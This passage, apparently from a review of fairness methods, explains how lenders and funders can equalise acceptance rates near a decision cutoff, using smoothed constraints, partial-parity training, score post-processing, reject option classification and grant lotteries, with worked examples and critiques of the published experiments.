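### Smoothing on both sides of the cutoff

SLIDE ignores people just below the cutoff, but a surrogate can slope on both sides. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) analyses one that does, for a model whose score is a probability and whose cutoff is ½. It replaces the count with

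φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − ½)/τ))

which is near 0 well below the cutoff, exactly one half at the cutoff and near 1 well above it. Here τ controls how steep the curve is.

The paper proves that a small τ concentrates the gradient near the cutoff. The effect of one person's score on the surrogate gap is at most

(c/τ) × e^(−|x − ½|/τ)

where c depends on the person's group. As τ shrinks to zero, the gradient comes only from people at the cutoff. The decline is fast. Compared with someone exactly at the cutoff, a person at a distance of τ has 79 percent as much influence, a person at 5τ has 2.7 percent, and a person at 10τ has about 0.02 percent. With τ = 0.01, an applicant with a predicted probability of 60 percent has almost no influence.

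This surrogate directly raises the scores of people in group B who were narrowly rejected, which SLIDE does not do. But the quantity it measures still includes everyone, so the theorem doesn't turn an ordinary parity constraint into one for borderline cases. People far from the cutoff still help determine which group is ahead and when the gap has closed.

A second theorem limits the difference between the smoothed gap and the true one. If the density of scores near the cutoff is at most L in both groups, the difference is at most 4Lτ log 2, plus a term that becomes negligible when τ is small. L = 2 means that at most about 2 percent of either group falls within any single percentage point of predicted probability near the cutoff. With that L and τ = 0.01, the difference is at most about 5.5 percentage points. A bank with an acceptance gap of 15 points could still learn something from the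 smoothed gap, but it would need a smaller τ to enforce a constraint of 1 point.

Some methods skip the smoothing and compare the groups' average predicted probabilities. The paper proves that no rescaling can make this comparison reliable. If everyone in A has a probability of 51 percent and everyone in B has 49 percent, the averages differ by only 2 percentage points, but the acceptance rates differ by 100. If everyone in A has 95 percent and everyone in B has 75 percent, the averages differ by 20 points, but the acceptance rates are equal because everyone is accepted.

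The paper's experiments support smoothing, though they test a different criterion, equal opportunity across many small groups that combine several characteristics, such as race, sex and age. On Adult, the model reached the same level of fairness with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 0.57 without smoothing and 0.43 with it. On German Credit, a small set of loan records, the gradient of the unsmoothed fairness term was too small to move the model away from its unconstrained version.

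### Turning a range of ranks into constraints

He et al. use a different approach because their constraint covers a range of ranks, and the people in that range change whenever the model changes. Strong partial parity also compares the groups at every possible cutoff. They first rewrite the constraint in a form that does not require identifying the people in the range.

Let the range run from α to β, and let κ be the permitted violation. They prove that a model satisfies the constraint exactly when, for every rank p with α ≤ p < β − κ(β − α), there is a score θ_p such that the share of each group above θ_p is at least p and at most p + κ(β − α).

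With a range from 25 to 50 percent and κ = 0.1, the permitted spread is 2.5 percentage points. At p = 30 percent, there must be a cutoff score that 30 to 32.5 percent of each group exceeds. The bank's current model has no such cutoff. About 30 percent of A scores above 640, but only 18 percent of B does. Lowering the cutoff to 620 raises B's share to about 30 percent, but A's to 45 percent.

The range contains infinitely many ranks, so He and colleagues check ten equally spaced ones. With two groups, a lower and an upper limit for each group at each rank give 40 constraints. The algorithm learns the ten scores θ_p along with the model's weights.

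The constraints apply at only ten ranks, so the groups' acceptance rates can differ by more at cutoffs between the learned scores. If the range is 25 points wide, neighbouring ranks are about 2.5 points apart, and the gap at such a cutoff could be roughly 2.5 points plus the permitted spread, even if every constraint holds. Setting κ to 0.01 permits a spread of only 0.25 points at the chosen ranks, but it does not guarantee a gap that small at every cutoff. Smoothly distributed scores would usually keep the gap well below the maximum, and a user who needs a firmer guarantee can add more ranks.

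The shares are still counts, so they need a smooth surrogate. The experiments use a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as a score goes from half a unit below each θ_p to half a unit above it. In a logistic model with its cutoff at 0, that range covers predicted probabilities from 38 to 62 percent, which is a wide strip. If training shrinks the model's weights, more people's scores fall in that range and the smoothed shares become less accurate.

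The weak form needs constraints at only one cutoff. The algorithm smooths each group's acceptance rate and converts it into the share of people accepted within the range. This share does not change while the acceptance rate stays above or below the range. If group A's rate is inside the range and group B's is below it, the constraint affects only A's rate, at least until B's enters the range.

### Solving the problem by repeated linearization

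The ramp makes the constraints continuous, but they are still hard to optimise. An algorithm that minimises a convex function, one that curves upward like a bowl, can't get stuck in a low point that isn't the lowest. The ramp is flat, then rises, then is flat again, so it isn't convex. It is, however, the difference of two convex functions:

ramp(x) = max(x + 0.5, 0) − max(x − 0.5, 0)

At x = 2, for example, this is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. He and colleagues write every constraint as a difference of this kind and then apply a method called the inexact difference-of-convex algorithm:

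1. Start with a model that satisfies the constraints. Setting all the weights to zero works, because everyone then gets the same score.
2. In each constraint, replace the convex function being subtracted with its tangent, a straight-line approximation, at the current weights. What remains is convex.
3. Solve the resulting problem approximately. If the worst violation exceeds a small tolerance, take a step that reduces it. Otherwise, take a step that reduces the loss.
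4. Use the solution as the new starting point and repeat from step 2.

Any model that meets the new constraint from step 2 also meets the smoothed constraint it replaced. A tangent to a convex function never lies above the function, so subtracting the tangent instead can overstate the violation but never understate it. Step 3 allows a small violation, but He and colleagues prove that with a suitable tolerance each new model still satisfies the smoothed constraints until the algorithm gets close to a solution.

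The algorithm finds what the paper calls a nearly ε-KKT point after at most Õ(ε⁻⁴) gradient calculations. The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions describe a point where no small change could reduce the loss without breaking a constraint, and ε is the error allowed in meeting them. "Nearly" means that part of the calculation may use a second point within a distance ε of the first. The tilde means that the bound omits logarithmic factors. Apart from those, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

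According to He and colleagues, this is the first such bound for the inexact algorithm when the constraints are themselves differences of convex functions. The bound covers the worst case and doesn't guarantee the best model, because a better one may exist elsewhere. It also requires, among other technical conditions, that each approximate problem have a solution that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare.

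For comparison, He and colleagues applied the rule from step 3 to the original problem without linearizing it. With the strong constraints, this simpler method did about as well as the linearized one on Adult and Bank, but on the law school data it had a higher loss and did not satisfy the constraints. With the weak constraints, it did slightly better on Bank. The main advantage of linearization is thus reliability, and the simpler method may do just as well on some data.

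### Experiments with partial parity

He and colleagues used versions of the same three datasets, with the intervals described earlier, such as ranks of 5 to 30 percent for Adult. They trained linear models on a laptop, using 100 to 400 rounds of linearization with 150 or 200 steps each. Their models take the sensitive attribute as an input and let the weight of every other feature differ between groups. US bank examiners would probably object to these models because they apply different standards to the groups.

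They compared their method with four others, using five random splits of the data. For each method, they varied the strictness of the fairness requirement and plotted accuracy against partial parity on the test data. Three of the four methods pursue other kinds of fairness:

- Group AUC fairness requires that a random person from one group outrank a random person from the other half of the time.
- Inter-group pairwise fairness requires that one group's repayers outrank the other group's defaulters as often as the reverse.
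- Intra-group pairwise fairness requires that the model be equally good at ranking repayers above defaulters within each group.

With the strong constraint, the method was more accurate than all four comparison methods at every level of partial parity on all three datasets. Its advantage over the three ranking methods is unsurprising, since none of them is designed to achieve partial parity. For instance, a model can satisfy the intra-group criterion even when one group's scores are far below the other's.

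The fourth method is a better comparison because it is also designed to achieve partial parity, adding any violation to the loss as a penalty. But the strong version penalises only the worst violation among the ten ranks, so at each step the fairness term addresses only one rank in one group. Its lower accuracy suggests that separate constraints and repeated linearization help, although the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

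The weak constraint had a smaller advantage. On the law school data it was the most accurate at every level of fairness. On Adult and Bank it was the most accurate only at high levels of fairness (a violation of roughly 0.15 or less), and about as accurate as the others at medium and low levels. Both intervals are 25 points wide, so if the acceptance rates are inside the interval, a violation of 0.15 corresponds to an acceptance gap of 3.75 percentage points. A bank that tolerated a larger gap would have gained little accuracy on these data by using this method.

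None of the four methods requires full parity, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy the partial constraint preserves relative to full parity. They also don't include ordinary parity at one cutoff. In the abstract of the 2026 version, He and colleagues repeat their claim of high predictive performance word for word and mention no comparison with full parity.

Partial and full parity would be easy to compare, because strong partial parity over ranks 0 to 100 percent is full parity. A researcher could train one model with that interval and another with 5 to 30 percent, using the same algorithm and scaling κ to permit the same acceptance gap, and then compare their accuracy. Without this comparison, the size of the benefit remains unknown.

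The method also has practical limits, some of which He and colleagues acknowledge. To see the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, a user has to train a new model for each value of κ. Every step uses all the training data, whereas large neural networks usually train on small batches.

### Fitting the constraint to too few people

A model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new applicants. The risk is greatest when the gradient depends on few people. If group B has 25 people in the band, the algorithm may close the gap by fitting peculiarities of those 25 that new applicants will not share.

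*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows that a fairness penalty can reduce disparities among small groups much more on the training data than on new people. The paper used a benchmark with preset disparities and penalized models for differences in equal opportunity, without adjusting the penalty for group size. Among groups with weak statistical evidence of a disparity, a strong penalty cut the average difference from 18.5 to 9.5 percentage points on the training data, but only from 20.0 to 16.3 on the test data.

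The paper's alternative, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of a difference that exceeds what chance could explain, with a threshold of about two standard errors. At a similar log-loss, it reduced the test difference for the same groups to 12.9 points, although results varied by about 3 points between runs. On German Credit, where almost no difference was statistically significant, SAFER kept the log-loss near 0.53 under a fairly strong penalty. Without the threshold, the log-loss rose to 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a 50 percent chance.

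A bank could use the same kind of threshold for a narrow band, but a small group would be at a disadvantage. If the margin of error for acceptance rates inside the band were 20 points, the algorithm would largely ignore a real difference of 15 points. With or without a threshold, the bank should measure the gap on applicants whose records were not used in training.

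## Adjusting the scores of a trained model

A bank that already has a working model may not want to train a new one. It can keep the model and adjust its scores, which is called post-processing. These methods usually align the groups' scores over the whole range, but Charpentier and colleagues, Le Nhat and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each propose a method that aligns them over only part of it.

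The first two methods need outcomes to train the original model but not to adjust its scores. The adjustment requires only a sample of people whose groups are known, so the bank can include applicants it rejected.

### A penalty for each group and threshold

Charpentier and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train an ordinary regression model on people whose outcomes are known.
2. Choose a grid of K evenly spaced values that the adjusted scores may take.
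3. Choose one or more thresholds and, for each, the share of every group that should score at or below it.
4. On a second sample, without outcomes, find a penalty for each group at each threshold.
5. Give each person the grid value y that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(group's share of the population) × (y − original score)² + the group's penalties at every threshold that y does not exceed

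The penalty applies to scores at or below the threshold, so a positive penalty pushes people over the threshold and a negative one pulls them down. Step 4 minimises a convex function of the penalties, and at the minimum each group's share at each threshold matches the target.

Suppose the bank with the bell-curve scores wants to accept 37.5 percent of each group at its cutoff of 620, using whole-number scores. The constraint counts people at or below the threshold, so the bank has to set the threshold at 619, the highest score it rejects. Group A must lose the acceptances between 620 and 630, and group B must gain those between 610 and 620. The groups are equally large, so each has a population share of 0.5. Penalties of about −60.5 for A and 50 for B then give the right result:

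| Applicant | Cost of keeping the score | Cost of crossing the threshold | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 612 | 50 | 0.5 × 8² = 32 | 620 |
| B, 605 | 50 | 0.5 × 15² = 112.5 | 605 |
| A, 625 | 0 | 0.5 × 6² − 60.5 = −42.5 | 619 |
| A, 640 | 0 | 0.5 × 21² − 60.5 = 160 | 640 |

The method changes only scores between 610 and 620 in group B and between 620 and 630 in group A. An applicant from A who had 629 ends up one point below an applicant from B who had 611.

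If the user requires the groups to have equal shares at a threshold but doesn't specify the share, the same formula applies, except that the groups' penalties at that threshold must sum to zero. To cover a range of scores, Charpentier and colleagues place a series of thresholds inside it and fix the shares at its two ends.

### How fine the grid can be

For N people in the second sample, Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected violation is at most

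C × (√(1/N) + K²/N)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N or K. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from people for whom two grid values tie for the lowest sum, which a finer grid makes more common. A coarse grid has its own cost, because rounding the scores makes predictions worse by an amount proportional to 1/K. The paper suggests K = N^(1/3), which makes the second term and the rounding cost shrink at the same rate.

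This rule gives very coarse scores. With 10,000 people, K is about 22. On a credit scale from 300 to 850, the possible scores would be about 26 points apart, and a band from 610 to 630 could contain at most one of them. Scores in steps of one point would require a sample of about 167 million people.

The rule balances worst-case limits, so a finer grid may work well in practice. Charpentier and colleagues used 201 values in simulations with 4,000 people. Even if all 4,000 people had been in the second sample, K²/N would have been about 10. Since a violation can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that sample size unless C is very small. A bank that uses a fine grid should check the shares on new applicants instead of relying on the theorem.

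### Averaging the groups' scores above a threshold

Le Nhat and colleagues have a formula that needs no penalties. Here a person's rank is the share of their own group that scores at or below them, so the top scorer has rank 1. The user chooses a threshold a and the share p of each group that should score at or below it. The new score is

min(a, original score) if the person's rank is at most p
max(a, average of the groups' scores at that rank) if the rank is above p

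The average weights each group by its share of the population. Below rank p, people keep their scores, except that any score above the threshold becomes exactly a. Above rank p, people with the same rank get the same score whatever their group. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, no other way of meeting the constraint gives a smaller mean squared error. When the average falls below the threshold, the method gives people a score just above the threshold (0.00001 above it in the paper's experiments).

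For example, suppose two equally large groups have evenly spread scores, from 22 to 82 in A and from 18 to 58 in B. The threshold is 55 and p is 0.7. These are the scores of two people in each group, one just below rank p and one just above it:

| | Rank 0.69 | Rank 0.71 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 63.4 | 64.6 | 1.2 |
| A, after | 55 | 55.5 | 0.5 |
| B, before | 45.6 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
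| B, after | 45.6 | 55.5 | 9.9 |

Before the adjustment, 45 percent of group A and 7.5 percent of group B scored above 55. Afterwards, 30 percent of each group did. But the adjustment also widened the gap between two people in group B from 0.8 points to 9.9.

Nobody from B now scores between 46 and 55, and the 15 percent of A who used to score between 55 and 64 all score exactly 55. Le Nhat and colleagues' histograms of simulated data, with a threshold of 0 and p = 0.5, also show a gap before the threshold in one group's scores and a pile-up next to it in the other's.

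The constraint causes the jump, not this particular formula. Everyone above rank p must score above 55, while the best prediction for someone in B just below rank p is still about 46. Charpentier and colleagues' method also produced gaps in the bank example, from 610 to 620 in group B and from 619 to 630 in group A.

If the bank uses the score only to accept or reject, the size of the jump doesn't matter, since one of the two people in B gets the loan and the other doesn't in any case. But if the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, a difference of 0.8 points, which may be noise, becomes a large difference in the rates they are offered. The bank could avoid this by using the adjusted scores only for acceptance.

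The bank has to accept only scores strictly above 55 to keep the acceptance rates equal. If it also accepts the applicants piled up at exactly 55, it accepts 45 percent of A but 30 percent of B. Rounding the scores can also make the rates unequal, because it can erase a margin of 0.00001.

### Letting the method choose the share

If the user leaves p free, Le Nhat and colleagues' method sets it to about 0.78 in the example, so only 22 percent of each group score above 55, compared with 26 percent of all people before the adjustment. The method minimizes only the squared change in scores, which here lowers group A's share above 55 from 45 to 22 percent and raises group B's from 7.5 to 22 percent. If people with scores above 55 get loans, the bank makes fewer loans overall. A lender that doesn't want this can fix p itself.

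Fixing p also risks changing scores more than full parity would. If the bank required 70 percent of each group to score above 55, the method would have to raise many people's scores a lot. The mean squared change would be about 107, compared with 57 if the groups' scores matched over the whole range. A partial constraint is certain to change scores no more than full parity only when the fully equal scores would also satisfy it. They always do when the method chooses p, but they may not when the user chooses it.

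### A guarantee that ignores accuracy

Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected violation above the threshold is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of people from the smallest group in the second sample. The share of each group at or below the threshold approaches p at the same rate. Neither result requires the original model to be accurate, so a model that predicts badly can pass the fairness test, and the bank has to check its accuracy separately. In a further theorem about accuracy, Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the adjusted scores approach the best possible ones as the second sample grows, provided that the original model also improves and some conditions on the data hold.

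The steps of the proof imply a constant of about 5, so with 2,500 people from the smaller group, the violation is guaranteed to be at most 5/√2,500 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Halving this limit takes four times as many people. In practice the violation is usually smaller, and in the paper's simulations a moderate amount of data brought it close to zero.

### How much accuracy partial alignment saves

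How much a partial constraint changes the scores depends on how far apart the groups are in the part of the range it covers. In the example with evenly spread scores, the two groups differ by 4 points at the bottom and 24 at the top. The table shows how the change in scores varies as the threshold falls and the constraint covers more people. Each threshold is the groups' average score at rank p. The last column is the largest gap in acceptance rates that any cutoff would produce.

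| Part of each group covered | Threshold | Mean squared change in scores | Largest gap at any cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 40 points |
| Top 10% | 65 | 17 | 37 points |
| Top 30% | 55 | 35 | 30 points |
| Top 50% | 45 | 47 | 23 points |
| Everyone | – | 57 | 0 points |

If the original scores are the best possible predictions, the mean squared change in scores equals the increase in squared error. In that case, applying the constraint to only the top 30 percent increases the error by 38 percent less than full parity does, and applying it to the top half increases it by 18 percent less. If the groups differed mainly at the bottom, the same constraints would add much less error.

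The experiments follow this pattern. Le Nhat and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, with 10,000 people for the adjustment and 10,000 for testing, and on three real datasets:

- Law School, with 22,342 students, where the model predicts grades and the groups are white and non-white students.
- Communities and Crime, with 1,994 US communities, where the model predicts the violent crime rate and the groups depend on the share of African-American residents.
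- California Housing, with 20,640 census areas, where the model predicts house values and the groups are the north and south of the state.

They held out 20 percent of each real dataset for testing. Of the rest, they used 70 percent to train a random forest and 30 percent for the adjustment. They repeated this 20 times and compared the results with the original model and with full parity. As they lowered the threshold, the squared error rose from the original model's level towards that of full parity, while the largest gap between the groups fell. They report that the groups' scores matched above the threshold in every setting.

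On the Law School dataset, this result is better than the theory guarantees. Only 1,701 of the students are non-white, which leaves about 408 for the adjustment. With a constant of 5, the guaranteed limit is about 25 percentage points.

Charpentier and colleagues ran 30 simulations in which, before capping, group B's outcomes were 15 to 65 points higher than group A's for the same features. They placed three thresholds at the quartiles of the original scores and compared the results with parity over a selected range and with full parity. Adding thresholds reduced the largest gap between the groups but moved the scores further from those of the original model. Matching the whole distribution could distort the predictions substantially. They found the same pattern in the Communities and Crime data, where constraints at a few thresholds typically reduced accuracy less than full parity did.

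He and colleagues' experiments don't include this comparison with full parity, which these two papers partly provide. Partial constraints reduced accuracy less than full parity did, but the size of the difference is specific to each dataset and threshold. Charpentier and colleagues also mainly measure how far the adjusted scores are from the original model's scores, not how well they predict real outcomes. If the original model is wrong about one group, moving away from its scores could improve predictions.

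All these datasets have numerical outcomes, such as grades or crime rates, and neither paper measures how many accept-or-reject decisions would be wrong. Neither compares its method with training a model under the constraint, so a bank can't tell from them which approach would cost less.

### Reordering the top scorers

FairPOT, the method of Liu and colleagues, aims at fairness in the ranking of people across groups. The group it adjusts is the one whose repayers outrank the other group's defaulters less often than the reverse. Its partial version works like this:

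1. Take the people whose scores are in the top share α of everyone, and separate them by group.
2. Match the scores of the disadvantaged group to those of the other group so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. This amounts to pairing people by rank.
3. Replace the scores of the top share λ of the disadvantaged group's members in this region with the scores they were matched to. Leave all other scores alone.
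4. For a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, interpolate between the adjustments for the nearest scores in the training data.

Among the six top scorers in the earlier ranking example, group A has repayers at 680 and 660 and a defaulter at 650, and group B has repayers at 670 and 640 and a defaulter at 630. Only one of B's repayers outranks A's defaulter. With λ = 1/3, the method moves only B's top scorer, from 670 to 680, so the repayer at 640 still ranks below A's defaulter. With λ = 2/3, it also moves that repayer, from 640 to 660. Both of B's repayers now outrank A's defaulter, and the ranking gap falls from 0.5 to zero.

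The three people from B are still the only ones from their group in the top region. The method never changes who is in the region, because everyone it moves gets a score from within the region. A hospital that treats exactly the top 10 percent of patients would therefore treat the same people after an adjustment with α = 0.1, and only their order of priority would change. Acceptance rates can change only if the cutoff lies inside the region.

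Moving only some people's scores can also put members of the same group in the wrong order. Suppose B's top scores are 700 and 690, and A's are 660 and 650. If the method moves only B's top scorer, that person drops from 700 to 660 and falls behind the one at 690. This case is realistic, since Liu and colleagues note that the disadvantaged group can have the higher average score. A bank could prevent this reordering by rejecting any value of λ that changes the order within a group.

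### Experiments on top-scoring people

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated people and three real datasets. The Bank dataset contains 45,211 clients, divided into two groups at age 25, and COMPAS contains 7,214 criminal records, divided by sex. The third has 43,945 clinical records for predicting autism, which doctors had diagnosed in 3.1 percent of male and 1.0 percent of female patients. The top region was 30 percent of people, except in the autism data, where it was 10 percent.

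The FairPOT paper compares its method with an unadjusted XGBoost model and three other ways of adjusting scores. One rescales the disadvantaged group's scores, another moves both groups towards a common distribution, and the third, xOrder, reorders people directly. Almost every setting of λ improved both fairness and accuracy in the top region relative to XGBoost on the three real datasets, but only some settings did on the simulated data. xOrder was sometimes slightly more accurate, but often had a larger fairness gap than XGBoost.

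Much of the gain in accuracy came from a second model that Liu and colleagues trained before the fairness step. They trained it to rank people well in the top region, using the XGBoost score as an additional input. The table gives the probability that a person with a positive outcome outranks one with a negative outcome within that region, before any fairness adjustment.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Second model |
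|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| Bank | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| COMPAS | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| Autism | 0.633 | 0.749 |

On the autism data, the second model was already 0.116 better than XGBoost. FairPOT should therefore be compared with that model, because a gain over XGBoost doesn't show that FairPOT improved fairness without reducing performance.

The results also look somewhat better than a hospital could expect, because the researchers tried 11 values of λ and kept the best combinations of accuracy and fairness on the test data. A hospital has to choose λ before it knows its new patients' outcomes.

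These experiments are weak evidence of how much accuracy a partial adjustment preserves, because the competing methods also changed only the top region. The closest evidence is from a separate test over the whole range of scores, where moving both groups to a common distribution produced a smaller fairness gap than FairPOT on the autism data but substantially reduced accuracy. Users also can't adjust that method's balance between fairness and accuracy, as they can with FairPOT by changing λ.

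FairPOT took about 361 seconds on the autism data, compared with 2,126 seconds for xOrder and under 2 seconds for each of the other two methods. This running time isn't a serious obstacle, because sorting each group's scores would find the same pairs much faster than the general matching procedure.

A bank that expects to change its cutoff often might prefer a constraint over the whole range of thresholds. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2025) requires the two groups' ROC curves to stay within a chosen distance of each other at every threshold. The method can't raise a group's curve above the original model's, but it can lower one by making some decisions at random. It therefore narrows the gap by making predictions worse for the group with the better curve.

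### Knowing each applicant's group

All of these methods require the applicant's group to adjust a new score. In the example with a threshold of 55, an applicant with a score of 58 gets 55 if she belongs to A, because her rank there is 0.6. If she belongs to B, she gets 70, because she is at the top of that group. Whether the bank may use an applicant's group in this way is partly a legal question.

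A bank can adjust scores for full demographic parity without knowing an applicant's group at the time of the decision. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri, 2024) uses a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features. The result depends on how accurate that prediction is, and the bank still needs data on people whose groups are known to train the second model.

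*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) reports that few similar methods exist for weaker constraints, and proposes one. That method relaxes demographic parity by penalising departures from it, but does not single out a range of scores. A lender that wants parity only near its cutoff and doesn't know its applicants' groups would have to adapt one of these methods itself.

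## Changing decisions for borderline applicants

A bank can also leave the scores as they are and change only the decisions inside the band. In the two-sided version of the earlier example, the bank accepts 60 of the 140 applicants from group A in the band and 40 of the 110 from group B. The bank could instead decide these 250 cases by group, by lottery or by human review.

### Reject option classification

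Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed deciding by group in 2012. They called their method reject option classification, after models that "reject" a case by declining to make a prediction when they are too uncertain. The rule is simple:

1. Outside the band, keep the model's decision.
2. Inside the band, accept everyone from the disadvantaged group and reject everyone else.

The original method centres the band on a predicted probability of 50 percent, but a bank could centre it on its own cutoff. In the example, the bank would reject all 140 borderline applicants from A and accept all 110 from B. It would then accept 390 people from A and 370 from B, reducing the acceptance gap from 15 points to 2. Only 130 decisions would change, because 80 of the borderline applicants from A had already been rejected and 40 of those from B had already been accepted. The rule has the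 same effect as a separate cutoff for each group. With a band from 610 to 630, applicants from A need more than 630, and applicants from B need only 610.

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, justify the rule with a model of how biased decisions arise. A decision maker first scores an applicant on merit, then adds a fixed amount b if the applicant is from the favoured group and subtracts b otherwise. Suppose b is 10 points and the cutoff is 620. An applicant from A who merits a score of 612 gets 622 and a loan, while an applicant from B who merits 628 gets 618 and is rejected. Everyone who receives a wrong decision has a biased score within 10 points of the cutoff, so applying the rule within that band reverses all the wrong decisions and no others.

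The argument works only if the bias is the same for everyone and the bank knows how large it is. If b is really 2 points, an applicant from A with a score of 629 should have scored 627, and a bank using a 10-point band wrongly rejects her. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating the band's width from a dataset free of discrimination or asking an expert. But a bank with such a dataset could train its model on it and would have less need for a correction.

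The paper offers two other ways to pick the cases. One selects people for whom several models make different predictions. The other adds situation testing, which compares a borderline person with similar people to see whether past decisions treated them differently. This makes the correction more selective than reversing every decision in the band. Kamiran and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four real datasets.

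They warn, however, that removing a whole gap can lead to reverse discrimination if something legitimate explains part of it. Suppose a university accepts 44 percent of men and 26 percent of women, and more women apply to medicine, where places are scarce:

| | Men who apply | Women who apply | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Arts | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

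To find the explained part, the paper's formula takes the average of the two acceptance rates in each subject and multiplies it by the difference between the shares of men and women who apply:

(0.4 − 0.6) × 0.15 + (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.55 = 0.08

The choice of subject thus explains 8 points of the 18-point gap, and the paper calls the other 10 illegal discrimination. A university that used the band to close the entire gap would overshoot by about 8 points on this measure.

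In practice, the band may be made as wide as needed to reach a target acceptance gap, rather than based on an estimate of bias. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, includes a version of reject option classification that by default tries 100 cutoffs and 50 band widths to find a combination that keeps the gap within 5 percentage points. If the bank's scores follow the bell curves described earlier and the cutoff stays at 620, a band of about 7 score points on either side is enough to meet that limit. A band of 10 points on either side closes the gap completely, and a wider one gives group B the higher acceptance rate.

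New applicants may still produce a larger gap. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of 20 bias-reduction tools and could not find a statement of what fairness guarantee, if any, this one offers.

### Drawing lots within the band

If the bank considers the 250 borderline applicants indistinguishable, it can allocate the 100 loans among them by lottery. Everyone in the band then has a 40 percent chance, so on average 56 people from A and 44 from B get loans. This brings the totals to about 446 loans for A and 304 for B.

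| Rule for the band | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Overall gap | Accepted inside the band (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cutoff | 450 | 300 | 15 points | 43% and 36% |
| Reject option | 390 | 370 | 2 points | 0% and 100% |
| Lottery (average) | 446 | 304 | 14 points | 40% and 40% |

The lottery gives borderline applicants equal chances but barely changes the overall gap. Reject option classification nearly closes the overall gap by treating borderline applicants as unequally as possible. Some arithmetic explains why the bank can't have both. Let r_A and r_B be the shares of each group's borderline applicants that the bank accepts. The band contains 14 percent of A and 11 percent of B, and the clear accepts already put A ahead by 13 points, so

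overall gap in points = 13 + 14 × r_A − 11 × r_B

If the bank accepts the same share r of both groups inside the band, the gap is 13 + 3r, which is between 13 and 16 points. To make the gap smaller than 13 points, the bank has to accept a larger share of B's borderline applicants than of A's. Even accepting all of B's and none of A's leaves a gap of 2 points. The bank can therefore either use borderline cases to bring the overall rates closer together or treat borderline applicants from both groups alike. Constraints on ranks avoid this conflict because they change the scores and therefore who is in the band.

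The two rules cost about the same, but the lottery reduces the overall gap far less. Suppose the band covers people with an 88 to 92 percent chance of repaying, as in the earlier calculation, with applicants spread evenly across it. On average, the bank then expects to earn $100 from lending to a narrow accept and to lose $100 from lending to a narrow reject. Reject option classification replaces 60 narrow accepts with 70 narrow rejects, which costs $13,000 in expected profit. The lottery replaces an average of 60 narrow accepts with 60 narrow rejects, which costs $12,000.

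The result of a single draw can also differ from the average. In 95 percent of draws, about 48 to 64 of the 100 winners would come from A, so the two groups' acceptance rates inside the band could differ by up to 12 percentage points in either direction. The bank could prevent this by drawing exactly 56 winners from A and 44 from B, but then a person's group would affect which draw they entered.

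### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have tried lotteries on real applicants, partly because expert judgement is least reliable near the cutoff. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) say that agreement between reviewers is low, particularly for proposals near the funding line. They propose a statistical ranking that accounts for this uncertainty, with a lottery for proposals that it can't clearly place above or below the line.

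Staff at the Swiss foundation draw lots only when the evaluation criteria can't separate a group of borderline applications. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reports that lotteries had decided 4.5 percent of project applications up to that point.

The best evidence on gaps between groups comes from the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a UK funder. In 2023, it replaced two grant schemes with one called Pushing the Frontiers, which can fund the highest-rated proposals directly and draw lots among those in the tier below. NERC (2025) compared about 600 applications to the new scheme with about 600 to the old ones. The award rate for white applicants was about 16 percentage points higher than for applicants of other ethnicities under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one.

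Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with the lottery. Other parts of the process changed at the same time, and the difference between the old and new gaps was within the range that chance could explain. NERC also calculated what would have happened if the draw had turned out differently:

| Gap in award rates | Actual draw | Typical draw |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | about 2 points | about 4 points |
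| Ethnicity | about 9 points | about 12 points |
| Disability | about 7 points | about 8 points |

The actual draw happened to favour women, applicants from ethnic minorities and applicants with disabilities, so another round with the same rules would probably have larger gaps. NERC explains that a partial lottery can't correct bias in the earlier decisions about which tier a proposal belongs in. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals could have done little to reduce the gaps. Similarly, if the bank in the example drew lots for its 750 loans among everyone except the clear rejects, it would accept about 442 people from A and 308 from B, a gap of 13 points.

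The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has gone further than NERC. Since 2022, its reviewers have only checked whether applications for small grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold, and the Academy has chosen among those that do by lottery. About 60 percent pass, so the lottery applies to most applicants, not just borderline ones. The Academy reports that 19 percent of applicants received a grant in one 2025–26 round. If the usual 60 percent passed the threshold, about one in three of them received a grant.

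The early results looked impressive. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that the share of successful applicants from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds had risen from 18 percent to over 27 percent. Later figures, in the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), include applications as well as awards:

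| | Share of applications | Share of awards | Success rate relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British, before | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Asian or Asian British, after | 19% | 17% | 89% |
| Black or Black British, before | 3% | 2% | 67% |
| Black or Black British, after | 4% | 3% | 75% |

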